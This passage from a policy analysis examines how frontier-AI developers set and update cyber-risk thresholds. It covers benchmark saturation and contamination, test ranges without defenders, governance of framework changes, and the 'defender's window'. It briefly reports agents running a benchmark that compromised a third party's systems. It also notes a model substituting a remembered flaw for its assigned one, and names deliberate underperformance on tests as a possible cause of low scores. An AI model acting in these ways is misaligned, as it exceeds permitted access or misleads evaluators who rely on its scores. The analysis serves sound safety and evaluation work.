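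| Middling | 50 | 30 | Yes | 6 |
| Weak | 5 | 2 | Yes | 4 |

The last column shows that, as models improve, they reach the weak group's level first and the strong group's last. A developer that uses only the strong group's level gets its warning after the other groups have been exposed for some time, and that delay grows as the strong group's defences improve.

Existing frameworks do some of this. The Frontier Model Forum notes that tiered thresholds let developers act well before a risk becomes intolerable. But neither of OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, is specifically for poorly protected targets, and a model also has to become more dangerous in other ways to move from High to Critical.

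One reason to leave weak targets out is that frontier frameworks deal with severe harm, and a break-in at one small firm falls far short of that, though a thousand simultaneous break-ins might be severe. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as an open question about "cumulative" help, where many novices each gain a little and together overwhelm defenders, rather than one attacker gaining enough for a single huge attack. A level for weak targets should therefore probably count how many organizations an attacker could break into with a given budget. In the example, the developer might act when 2,000 hours are enough to break into 500 weak organizations. Water companies and hospitals would still need a lower number, because a few successful attacks on them could do great damage.

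### Cost, vagueness and too many alarms

These proposals would make testing more expensive. Three groups of targets and two dates mean six sets of tests where there used to be one, and tests with human specialists take weeks. Several facts reduce the bill:

- A developer has to build the fixed-date targets only once.
- Weak targets take few hours to attack, so testing them is cheap.
- The fixed-date test can act as a screen. As long as strong targets are no easier to attack than on the fixed date, a model that fails to cross the fixed-date threshold can't cross the rolling one either, so the developer can skip the rolling test.

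In the example, the screen would let the developer skip the rolling test of strong targets for every model with an attack multiplier below 4. The developer would still need the tests on other groups unless it had fixed-date targets for those too. OpenAI already plans its testing in a similar way, with automated evaluations that keep up with frequent releases and occasional deeper studies that check whether the automated results can be trusted. The deeper studies could include the expensive rolling tests.

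A developer can answer a second complaint, that "strong", "middling" and "weak" are no more precise than "hardened", by attaching a list of specific conditions to each word. A weak organization might be one that installs critical fixes after 60 days, has nobody watching its network and runs at least one internet-connected system that its vendor no longer supports. Two evaluators who disagree about the word "weak" could still build the same network from that description.

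The boundaries would remain arbitrary, and an organization that takes 59 days would be no safer than one that takes 60. This matters little if the lists stay the same between assessments, because the developer is looking for change. Companies may also write different lists, which is a bigger problem because nobody could then compare their results.

The complaint about too many alarms is the hardest to answer. Weak organizations were easy to attack before AI, and most new models will probably cross any threshold that uses them as the reference point. If every crossing led to restrictions, developers would repeatedly withhold useful tools from defenders, and staff would learn to ignore the warnings. Holding back a new model also protects few people when public models can already break into weak targets.

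Part of the answer is to attach a different response to each level. After a crossing at the strong level, the developer could restrict who gets the model. After a crossing at the weak level, it could warn the affected sectors, watch its own service for signs of mass attacks, and pay for repairs in the software those organizations use. The developer could also have the weak level trigger a response only when the hours halve again, so that a model no better than its predecessors would not trigger one.

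The argument that other models are already available needs more care. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if companies include their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Responses such as paying for repairs avoid this problem because they remain worthwhile whatever competitors do. Restricting a model becomes less useful as similar models spread, but a developer that drops a restriction for this reason should publish the fixed-date figure alongside the decision. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers also prepare to reduce the combined risk from all models before it becomes unacceptable, which no single company's threshold can do.

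## Keeping the test targets current

A developer that reports both a fixed-date reading and a rolling one needs test targets for each, and these targets age. Old software and contamination can inflate a model's score. Tests also become saturated when models solve nearly every task, so a more capable model can't score any higher.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. By September it had retired both automated tests it had used for that level because models had saturated them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic had the same problem in the spring, when Claude Mythos Preview saturated nearly all existing cyber benchmarks, according to *Section 3*, a summary of part of that model's system card.

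### How ExploitBench wore out

ExploitBench, the older of OpenAI's two tests on the V8 engine, contains 41 known flaws. For each one, the model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the change that fixed it, and tries to build an exploit. It can earn partial credit for 16 milestones, up to running code of its own choosing. The model gets five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earns full credit.

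Astra scored 100% even at the lowest setting for how long it reasons before acting. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the score among the model's achievements, but the company warned in the system card that it may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw with a 2024 identifier and succeeded with that one.

The second flaw worked only because the test ran an old version of V8 that still contained it. Each later fix by the vendor therefore gives models another published flaw to recall and use against the old version.

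Whether flaws the model remembers spoil the test depends on its purpose. An attacker can also use them against an office that still runs a 2023 browser, so a test of the danger to organizations with outdated software should count them, but they are no evidence of danger to up-to-date software.

OpenAI's replacement set has 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which reproduces OpenAI's scores. The drop from 100% to 39% looks like a measure of how much Astra had remembered, but the two scores probably count different things. Since 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8 flaws, the newer score must average several attempts or include partial credit, and OpenAI describes it as a rate of successful code execution. If it is the success rate of single attempts, five attempts per flaw could succeed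 at least once on as many as

1 − 0.61⁵ ≈ 92%

of the flaws. The real figure would be lower, because some flaws resist every attempt. Still, the scoring rule alone could explain much of the gap, and OpenAI could settle the matter by scoring both sets in the same way.

The new set will also go out of date. Its flaws date from June to August 2026, so it is fresh only for models whose training data end before then.

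Keeping test targets private helps prevent models from relying on remembered answers, but models can still become good enough to solve nearly every task. SRE-Bench, which asks models to work out what a compiled program does without its source code, uses 19 programs written privately for the test. Astra solved 99.2% of its tasks within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A test's highest achievable score can also be well below 100%. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests how well models find flaws in two browser engines, OpenAI found that the public grading program could not reliably identify which flaw a model had found. Past a certain point, a better model would not have scored higher, because the remaining errors were the grader's. OpenAI improved the grading and reported the problem to the test's maintainer.

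### The tests behind the Critical ratings

ExploitGym, another test in the Astra assessment, uses 869 known flaws: 502 in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel. The model receives a flaw and an input that triggers it, and must break into a remote copy of the program. It earns no partial credit, and a second AI system checks that it used the intended flaw. Astra solved 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%.

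In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* described ExploitBench as a harder exploitation task than ExploitGym because it has more protections. Yet Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench and failed more than half of ExploitGym. This may be partly because Astra remembered some of the flaws and because ExploitBench's scoring is more generous. Comparing percentages from two tests can't show which has the harder targets.

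OpenAI's strongest evidence came from the specialists' tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The specialists could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer its research. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents. It broke out of the browser in 29 hours. The specialists then found that the build they had supplied lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. Its attack on the operating system took up to 12 hours.

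If the specialists had stopped at the first success, OpenAI would have reported a break-in to a browser that nobody runs. The second run makes the evidence much stronger, but outsiders can't repeat either test because OpenAI withheld the product names and detailed settings to protect systems that might still be unpatched.

Irregular ran the main outside test, FrontierCyber. It gives models a goal and real, current software and hardware, without planting flaws or telling the models where to look. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that older tests often rely on documented flaws and public write-ups, while one-off discoveries are hard to reproduce or compare across models. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the seven Elite ones.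 Irregular assigned these grades by predicting difficulty, and Astra's higher score on Hard than on Medium suggests the predictions are rough.

In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced the company's specialized model as "a major leap in security research". The table gives the figures from the model's system card, as Atom Heart Magazine reports them. Help Net Security gives the same ExploitGym score, rounded to 48.5%. CyScenarioBench is Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks, and a scenario counts as solved if the model completes it at least once.

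| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 42.43% | 48.45% |
| ExploitGym, hardened version | 29.69% | 36.94% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 85.38% | 87.02% |
| CyScenarioBench | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| FrontierCyber | 96 of 288 | 90 of 288 |

The two ExploitGym rows show how much the added protections reduced each model's successes. If both versions contain the same tasks, the protections prevented 30% of Astra's successes but only 24% of those by GPT-6 Cyber, the newer model.

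The specialized model did no better than the general one on FrontierCyber, and a gap of six challenges out of 288 could easily be chance. GPT-6 Cyber also failed all 15 of the hardest challenges.

### A Critical rating beside zero out of fifteen

OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to zero-day exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, so a model can meet it and still fail against the best-protected ones. It is harder to judge how well test results show that a model can exploit "many" such systems.

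OpenAI's specialists tested only two products. Irregular's results add variety, since Astra found zero-days in browsers, phones and databases, but some of these were less serious than they sound. In one browser challenge, Irregular had switched off the content sandbox, so a real attacker would also have needed a flaw to escape the sandbox. On a phone, Astra found a way for an app with permission to read text messages to change or delete them, which is much less serious than taking over the phone. The database flaw was more serious because it let anyone who could reach the server over the network run commands on it.

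None of these is obviously a critical system in the way a power station is. GPT-6 Cyber came closer to such a target when Dragos, a company that secures industrial equipment, tested it on a mock power plant. According to Dragos's chief AI officer, the model, given almost no instructions, found two zero-days in engineering software, exposing the settings that protect the plant's electrical equipment. OpenAI publicized this laboratory test at the launch, two months after it had rated Astra.

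The zero out of fifteen also needs careful interpretation. If the 15 challenges were a random sample of very hard targets, a model that could beat 18% of such targets would still fail all 15 about one time in twenty (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). Astra's zero out of seven is weaker evidence, since it is compatible with a success rate of up to about 35%. The results also depend on how much computing power the model could use. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes, so an attacker with more money might succeed where an evaluator's run failed.

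Irregular's descriptions of the targets that models struggle with have changed over time. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported clear limitations against "hardened" targets, while Astra's limit was "fully hardened" targets. The change may reflect real progress or just looser wording in one report. Readers could tell which if both labels had come with a list of the protections involved.

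The rating is a reasonable precaution because Astra broke into a current browser release and a hardened operating system without human guidance. But the rating does not show that the best-protected targets are exposed. OpenAI could make both points clear by reporting results on the fully hardened targets as a separate level. That level would also give an early warning, because it is the part of FrontierCyber where later models have the most room to improve.

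### Test ranges without defenders

The specialists' tests and FrontierCyber concern particular products. The best-known public results for whole networks come from UK AISI's test ranges, where the attacker starts with access to the network. In spring 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of them, a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones". UK AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks by itself. It drew no stronger conclusion because the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

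GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete a range when it finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In a later comparison in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the simulation, again with no defenders present. UK AISI wrote in July 2026 that its ranges "currently lack" active defenders, and it does not appear to have published a range result with them since.

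UK AISI's closest work is a defensive exercise. Over two weeks, staff used several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of the institute's own research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. The exercise tested a realistic, protected system but did not measure whether a security team would have caught an intruder.

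A range without defenders overstates a model's chances by an unknown amount, and the amount could be large. Suppose a model finishes a 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching it at each step, and every detection ended the attack, it would succeed in about

0.6 × 0.95³² ≈ 12%

of attempts. At 10% per step, the figure falls to about 2%. Real defenders can't see every step, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but even a modest security team could change the verdict.

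Irregular's smaller tests give another reason for adding defenders. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. On evasion, which tests whether a model can avoid defences, it rose only from 51% to 52%. The whole set has only 22 challenges, so the evasion figure is rough. Still, a range without defenders mainly tests the skills on which scores have reached 100% and leaves out evasion, where they barely changed.

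### A procedure for updating the tests

#### Date and version every target

For each target, the evaluator should record the product, the exact version, its release date and the protections switched on. Before the test begins, someone other than the person who built the target should compare it with the version customers receive. This check would have caught the problem with Astra's browser build. An entry might read: "Browser X, official release of 3 March 2027, all default protections on, source code provided."

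The test software needs a version number too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems. For Astra, OpenAI used a newer edition that runs entirely offline. This is safer, but scores from the two editions are not strictly comparable because models in the newer one have no internet access.

The evaluator should also record the access level. ETV Bharat reports that Astra refused every task on a test called RemoteExploitBench, even with Daybreak Blue access. A zero caused by refusals measures the safeguards, not what the model could do without them.

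If publishing the details would endanger users, the developer can share them with an outside evaluator immediately and publish them when most users have installed the fixes.

#### Record which models have already searched it

The entry should name the strongest model the vendor used to search the product for flaws and give the date of that search. It should also give the tested model's training cutoff date, so readers can tell which flaws its training data might include.

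Testing changes these records, because responsible evaluators report the zero-days their models find, as OpenAI and Irregular did with Astra's. Once the vendor fixes them, the next release is harder to exploit, and anyone can read about the flaws in the old one. By keeping both releases, an evaluator who repeats the test a year later can avoid choosing between a target that has changed and one whose answers may be public.

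#### Run an old set and a current set together

When the evaluator introduces a new set of targets, both the previous model and the new one should attempt both sets. Suppose the results are:

| | Old set | Current set |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 60% | 30% |
| New model | 80% | 50% |

The new model scores 20 points higher than the previous one on both sets, and both models score 30 points lower on the current set than on the old one. Comparing only the previous model's 60% on the old set with the new model's 50% on the current set would make the new model look weaker.

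FrontierCyber shows the same effect with real numbers. In September, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%. By November the test had grown to 288 challenges, and Astra solved 96 of them, or 33%. Comparing GPT-6 Cyber's 31% with Astra's September score would suggest a seven-point fall, but the gap on the same 288 challenges is two points. OpenAI's report allows the fair comparison because it includes Astra's result on the larger set.

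Astra first completed 9 of 10 CyScenarioBench scenarios, and later 8 of 11. If all ten original scenarios remained, it failed at least one that it had completed before, so either chance or a change in the set-up affected its score. Running each model several times would show how much its score usually varies.

The current set may be harder because both models remember the old answers or because the newer software is better protected, and the comparison still doesn't show which. To find out, the evaluator can compare a model's success rate on flaws published in the three months before its training data ends with its rate on flaws published in the three months after. Software changes little over six months, so a sudden drop, say from 80% to 45%, points to memory, while a gradual decline over several years points to better protection.

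#### Include defenders who react

A cyber range should have an undefended version, which keeps results comparable with earlier ones, and a version with a security team. If a model succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts without the team and 1 of 10 with it, the defenders probably explain most of the difference, though ten attempts give only a rough estimate.

Human defenders are expensive, and they learn the range after a few rounds. A cheaper first step is to install ordinary detection tools in the existing ranges and log the alerts a model sets off, even if nobody responds. The evaluator can then calculate how many attacks a team would have stopped if it had removed the intruder 30 minutes, four hours or a day after the first alert. The estimate is imperfect because a model might change its behaviour if it were being chased, and because human teams miss many alerts.

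AI defenders could take part in every run without tiring. But their skill would improve with each new model, so the evaluator would have to use one fixed version of the defender and record it like any other part of the target. Otherwise the evaluator couldn't tell whether a falling success rate came from a better defender or a weaker attacker.

#### Retire saturated tests before they stop being useful

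A test near its ceiling can't distinguish a good model from a much better one. At launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber solved 95% of RemoteExploitBench. It failed only one task, which implies that the test has about 20, so the next model can improve by one task at most.

Evaluators can roughly predict when models will exhaust a test. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that UK AISI found the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled in 4.7 months, faster than it had expected. If a test's longest task takes an expert 64 hours and the best current model can complete 8-hour tasks, three doublings at that rate will exhaust the test in about 14 months, or sooner if progress speeds up again. The replacement should be ready well before then, since the previous model needs to attempt both tests.

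The evaluator should decide in advance when to retire a test. For example, a test could stop counting as evidence that a model is below a threshold once any model has solved 80% of its tasks. Without such a rule, a developer could keep an easy test because its stable scores look reassuring, or drop a hard one after an inconvenient result. OpenAI explained why it retired its earlier tests, but not what score it counted as saturation.

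A retired test is still worth running occasionally because it takes few resources. If a new model does badly on tasks that its predecessors solved easily, the likely reasons are refusals, a faulty set-up or deliberate underperformance, and the evaluator should find out which before relying on the model's low scores on other tests.

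## Deciding when to revise a threshold and who decides

Evaluators routinely replace saturated tests, but a new test can change whether a model meets the threshold. A model that broke into last year's browser may fail against this year's. Whether to lift the model's restrictions is then a separate decision, which the developer can easily make by accident.

### Three decisions that look alike

Suppose a developer restricts a model in March because it broke into 12 of 20 test targets. In September the developer could do any of three things:

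- **Update the evidence.** Evaluators run the model more often against the same targets, or fix a faulty grader. The threshold means what it meant in March.
- **Update the reference point.** They replace the March versions of the targets with September versions, and the model now breaks into 7. The threshold means something different, although nobody has edited its wording.
- **Relax the safeguards.** The developer lets more people use the model because defenders have improved.

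The decisions need different evidence and should probably fall to different people. One workable division is:

| Decision | What it changes | Evidence it needs | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the evidence | What the developer knows about the model | Repeated runs on the same targets | The evaluators |
| Update the reference point | What the threshold means | Results on the old and the new targets | People with no part in the release decision, who publish the change |
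| Relax the safeguards | Who can use the model, and for what | Fixes installed by the organizations at risk, not only released by vendors | Senior leadership, with a published outside opinion and a board that can reverse it |

Updating the targets could relax a model's safeguards without anyone deciding to. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sensibly treats a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule it out. But under a rolling reference, ruling it out gets easier each time the targets harden. A developer could prevent this unintended relaxation by keeping a model's safeguards in place until someone makes a separate, recorded decision to remove them.

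### Who can change the frameworks

OpenAI commits in its Preparedness Framework to a review at least once a year. The Safety Advisory Group considers proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group. The board's safety committee can review decisions and demand reports, but only the full board can reverse a decision. The person who decides whether to release a model therefore also decides whether to change the rule that the model must meet.

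OpenAI's governance framework, written for regulators, is stricter about procedure. The legal department oversees updates. Material updates go to two boards, and OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. The company also assesses the framework every 12 months, taking into account new model capabilities, incidents and new industry best practice.

Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the risk report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. This exception doesn't account for changes in the targets' defenses. If hospitals start taking twice as long to install security fixes, the risk from a model grows even if the model stays the same. A more general clause requires an update whenever the basis for accepting a risk has weakened. That clause might cover such a change, but the examples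 given with it are about the model, its uses and serious incidents.

The targets would fit better in another part of the same document. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification "may no longer hold", and one of those conditions could be a figure for how fast organizations install fixes.

OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 but does not appear to have published it. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices. In early November, the newest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* page did not include a new version of the Preparedness Framework. Later that month, the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at each stage of development but did not announce a new version.

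The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical under the old text. OpenAI had meanwhile tightened its practice in other ways, such as monitoring all use of Astra with tools once it suspected critical cyber abilities. A reader who relied on the framework alone would have missed these changes.

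California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. It should apply to Anthropic, Google and Meta too, because it defines "large" partly by annual revenue above $500 million. The law doesn't require them to keep any particular threshold. Anthropic's policy in force in January 2026 required board approval for changes, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. By July, the policy no longer contained the cyber wording that the Frontier Model Forum had recorded.

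A yearly review is also slow for this field. OpenAI went from its first High rating in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in about seven months, so a company that reviewed its thresholds every January would have missed the whole change.

### When a competitor releases a similar model

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a competitor already had. This fairly describes the competitor clause in OpenAI's framework but omits its conditions, such as a public announcement and rigorous confirmation of the rival's release.

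A rival's release can also affect the outcome less visibly, when the advisory group judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. The group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' models already create. The framework doesn't require the public announcement or the other conditions at this step.

Other developers have also taken rivals into account. Google DeepMind said in the 2025 versions of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. The test in Meta's first framework was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's release could bring a model below the threshold without a separate clause about rivals. Meta's 2026 wording, "substantially contribute", seems to depend less on what others have released.

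OpenAI's framework has no similar clause for improved defenses. If targets become harder, an undated threshold may stop applying without an announcement. OpenAI could close this gap by adapting the conditions it sets for responding to competitors. It would confirm that targets have hardened, show that the overall risk won't rise, and publish the change.

Around December 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits that would change as confidence in safeguards grows. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they want to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity depends only on the model and the text, so hardened browsers can't lower it, and it can't show whether anyone is safer. The Greek outlet InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that the published values come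 from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. The proposal doesn't say who would enforce the limits.

### The incentive to find that defenders have caught up

A developer that judges its own rolling reference benefits from a milder verdict because it can sell the model sooner and to more customers. It can get that verdict without lying because it chooses the targets.

Suppose the developer of the model that broke into 12 of 20 products in March had given the vendors of 10 of them early access, and that by September those vendors had fixed most of the flaws the model found.

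| Products | Broken into in March | Broken into in September |
|---|---|---|
| 10 whose vendors had the model | 6 | 1 |
| 10 whose vendors did not | 6 | 6 |
| All 20 | 12 | 7 |

The developer could truthfully report 1 of 10, 7 of 20 or 6 of 10. The first figure covers the products it knows best because it worked with their vendors, so it might choose those products without meaning to favour itself. An outsider who saw only the first figure would conclude that the danger had nearly passed.

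In 2026 OpenAI rated Astra Critical, paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, all at some sacrifice, so its conduct was not simply lenient. A severe rating can also help sell a security product, however. A company's restraint in one year is weak evidence that it will show restraint the next, particularly if rivals release similar models with fewer restrictions.

Outside assessors could reduce the problem. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. Their first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they don't cover whether cyber targets have hardened. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi approves of the four choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

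Apollo says that in these assessments OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms would also suit reference points well. An assessor working under them could pick the 20 products, keep their names private until users had installed the fixes, and publish all three rows of the table.

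### What a frozen reference costs defenders

Forbidding updates and keeping the targets as they were on a fixed date would guard against self-serving updates, but defenders would lose useful tools. Suppose everyone has installed the fixes for the flaws that led to a restriction. The restriction no longer protects anyone from those flaws, but it still stops security teams from using the model to look for new ones.

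OpenAI accepted a cost of this kind with Astra, whose safeguards it expected to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

How much a frozen reference harms defenders depends on what other access they have. If approved defenders can use the full model while the public gets a restricted one, a bank or browser vendor loses little. A small software firm without approval loses more, as does a volunteer maintainer whose application is still pending. The objection is therefore most serious where access programmes are weakest, and it is at least as good a reason to speed up approval as to loosen the threshold.

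A developer can also relax its safeguards in stages. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* reports that OpenAI wants to be able to limit or revoke access after release if it detects misuse. That works for a model running on the company's own servers, but nobody can recall published weights, so publishing them requires much stronger evidence that defenders have caught up.

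### Testing the claim of a "defender's window"

OpenAI's claim that defenders have a temporary advantage matters for deciding when to relax safeguards. In August 2026, Brockman wrote that this window was "open now" and that open-weight models were only a few months behind the strongest closed ones. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* also describes a limited window and predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread within months. An undated page is titled *The defender's window is closing*.

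These statements don't contradict each other, because a window can be open and closing at once. But none of them gives a measurement that would show when it has closed. OpenAI can also draw a conclusion that suits it commercially in either case. It can argue that defenders should get strong models quickly while the window is open, and that restricting its own models achieves less once the window closes, because attackers then have similar ones.

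The claim becomes testable if the window means the time defenders have left after installing their fixes:

time to spare = day attackers get a comparable model − day the fix is installed

Suppose defenders get a model on day 0 and a vendor takes 60 days to search its product and release the fixes. If attackers get a comparable model "a few months" later, that could mean day 90 or day 180. The middle row below uses 43 days, the median time Verizon reported for fixing flaws already under attack. The other numbers are invented.

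| Organization | Fix in place | To spare if attackers take 90 days | To spare if they take 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of an online service that the vendor patches itself | Day 60 | 30 days | 120 days |
| Organization that takes 43 days to install | Day 103 | 13 days too late | 77 days |
| Organization that takes 200 days to install | Day 260 | 170 days too late | 80 days too late |

The window can be open for the first organization while it is closed for the last. Whether it is open for the middle one depends on what "a few months" means. Attackers also may not need to wait for an open-weight model, because they can try to get around the restrictions on a closed one. In OpenAI's tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and other protections back up the refusals, but some risk remains.

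A large gap between what restricted and freely available models can do to the same current targets would be evidence that the window is open, provided fixes reach users before the gap closes. In July the gap was large on the older V8 test, where the best closed models took over the browser engine in about half the tasks and Kimi K3 never did.

Progress on fixes is less encouraging. In November, Anthropic's public records showed about 3% of its individually listed open-source findings as fixed. Defenders there had a head start but had mostly not yet been able to use it.

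Three observations would suggest that the window had closed:

- An open-weight model breaks into current targets about as often as the restricted model did when defenders first received it.
- The number of flaws that attackers exploit rises well above its earlier level. Rapid7's count was still about 40 in the second quarter of 2026.
- Attackers exploit flaws that defenders' models had already found but nobody had fixed.

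The evidence from 2026 is consistent with a period when large vendors, and customers whose software they update directly, were ahead of attackers. It gives much weaker support to the claim that defenders in general were ahead. A developer that wants to relax a safeguard because defenders are ahead should have to say which defenders it means.

### How "state of the art" duties stay current

European law has used moving security standards for years. Three laws are the most relevant:

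- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations that handle personal data to take security measures appropriate to the risk, taking account of the "state of the art" and the cost.
- The NIS2 directive imposes a similar duty on organizations in sectors such as energy, health and water.
- The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of products with digital elements. They must, among other things, protect data with state-of-the-art mechanisms and ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Most of its duties, as adopted in 2024, apply from December 2027.

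Legislators don't have to edit these texts when a better defence becomes common. The last duty also becomes stricter as models improve, because a better model can find a way to exploit a known flaw that seemed harmless.

Several bodies share the work of keeping the standards current. Under the GDPR, national data protection authorities and courts decide whether a firm's security was adequate. Under NIS2, national authorities enforce the rules, the European Commission can set detailed technical requirements, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives guidance. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, European standards bodies write technical standards, and a product that meets them is presumed to comply. In each case, a company first judges its own security, but someone else can overrule it.

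German legal practice distinguishes three standards: the generally accepted rules of technology, the state of the art, and the state of science and technology. The first covers methods that practitioners already use widely, and the last covers the newest methods that research supports. A developer could similarly specify which standard "hardened" refers to, since at present the word might mean the ordinary standard or the best one anywhere.

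Small firms get different treatment under each law. The GDPR's security duty applies to them, but they can weigh cost and risk in meeting it. NIS2 mostly applies to organizations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in annual turnover and assets, though it also covers some smaller critical providers, and size affects what counts as proportionate. The Cyber Resilience Act covers small manufacturers but simplifies their paperwork and exempts them from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline for the first report of an attack.

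These allowances are fair to the firms, but a small water company may meet its legal duty, or have none under NIS2, and still be easy to break into. Whoever maintains a threshold can borrow the law's method of updating a standard but shouldn't treat compliance as proof that a firm is hard to attack. The method is also imperfect, since formal standards can take years to write and a firm may learn only after a breach that its regulator expected more.

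### What should trigger a review

A developer can keep a yearly review as a minimum and list events that trigger an earlier one. The figures below are starting points that it could adjust with experience.

| Trigger | Sign to watch for | Decision to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| New model generation | On fixed-date targets, attackers using the new model need half the hours they needed with the last one | Evidence, then safeguards |
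| Saturated test | Any model solves 80% of the tasks | Evidence |
| Change in patching delay | The median time to install fixes moves by a quarter since the last review | Reference point and safeguards |
| Widening gap between groups | The slowest group's patching time, divided by the fastest group's, rises by half | Separate levels for each group |
| Comparable open-weight model | It matches the restricted model on current targets | Safeguards |

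The median patching time Verizon reported rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025, an increase of about 34%, so the patching trigger would have fired. Someone would then have had to ask whether a verdict based on quickly patched systems still applied, but the increase alone wouldn't have justified a stricter threshold.

Measuring the gap between fast and slow organizations requires two figures: the ratio of their patching times and the slow group's own patching time. If fast organizations cut their patching time from 10 days to 5 while slow ones stay at 60, the ratio doubles from 6 to 12, but the slow group is no slower than before. The higher ratio means a reference based on the fast group now represents other organizations less well. The slow group's own time shows whether its exposure has changed.

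The developer should be quicker to tighten safeguards than to loosen them. If a trigger points towards tighter safeguards, the developer can tighten them while the review is still under way, because it can undo the change in a few weeks if the alarm was false. It could wait to loosen safeguards until two successive reviews agree, at least one of them by an outsider using targets that the developer did not choose.

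The developer also shouldn't be the only one watching for triggers, since it could overlook an inconvenient one. Vendors' patch dates and counts of exploited flaws are public, so a national testing institute could follow them and announce when a trigger has been met. Data on patch installation are harder to get because security companies hold most of them. From September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws in their products to national response teams and ENISA, which could publish totals by product type without naming anyone.
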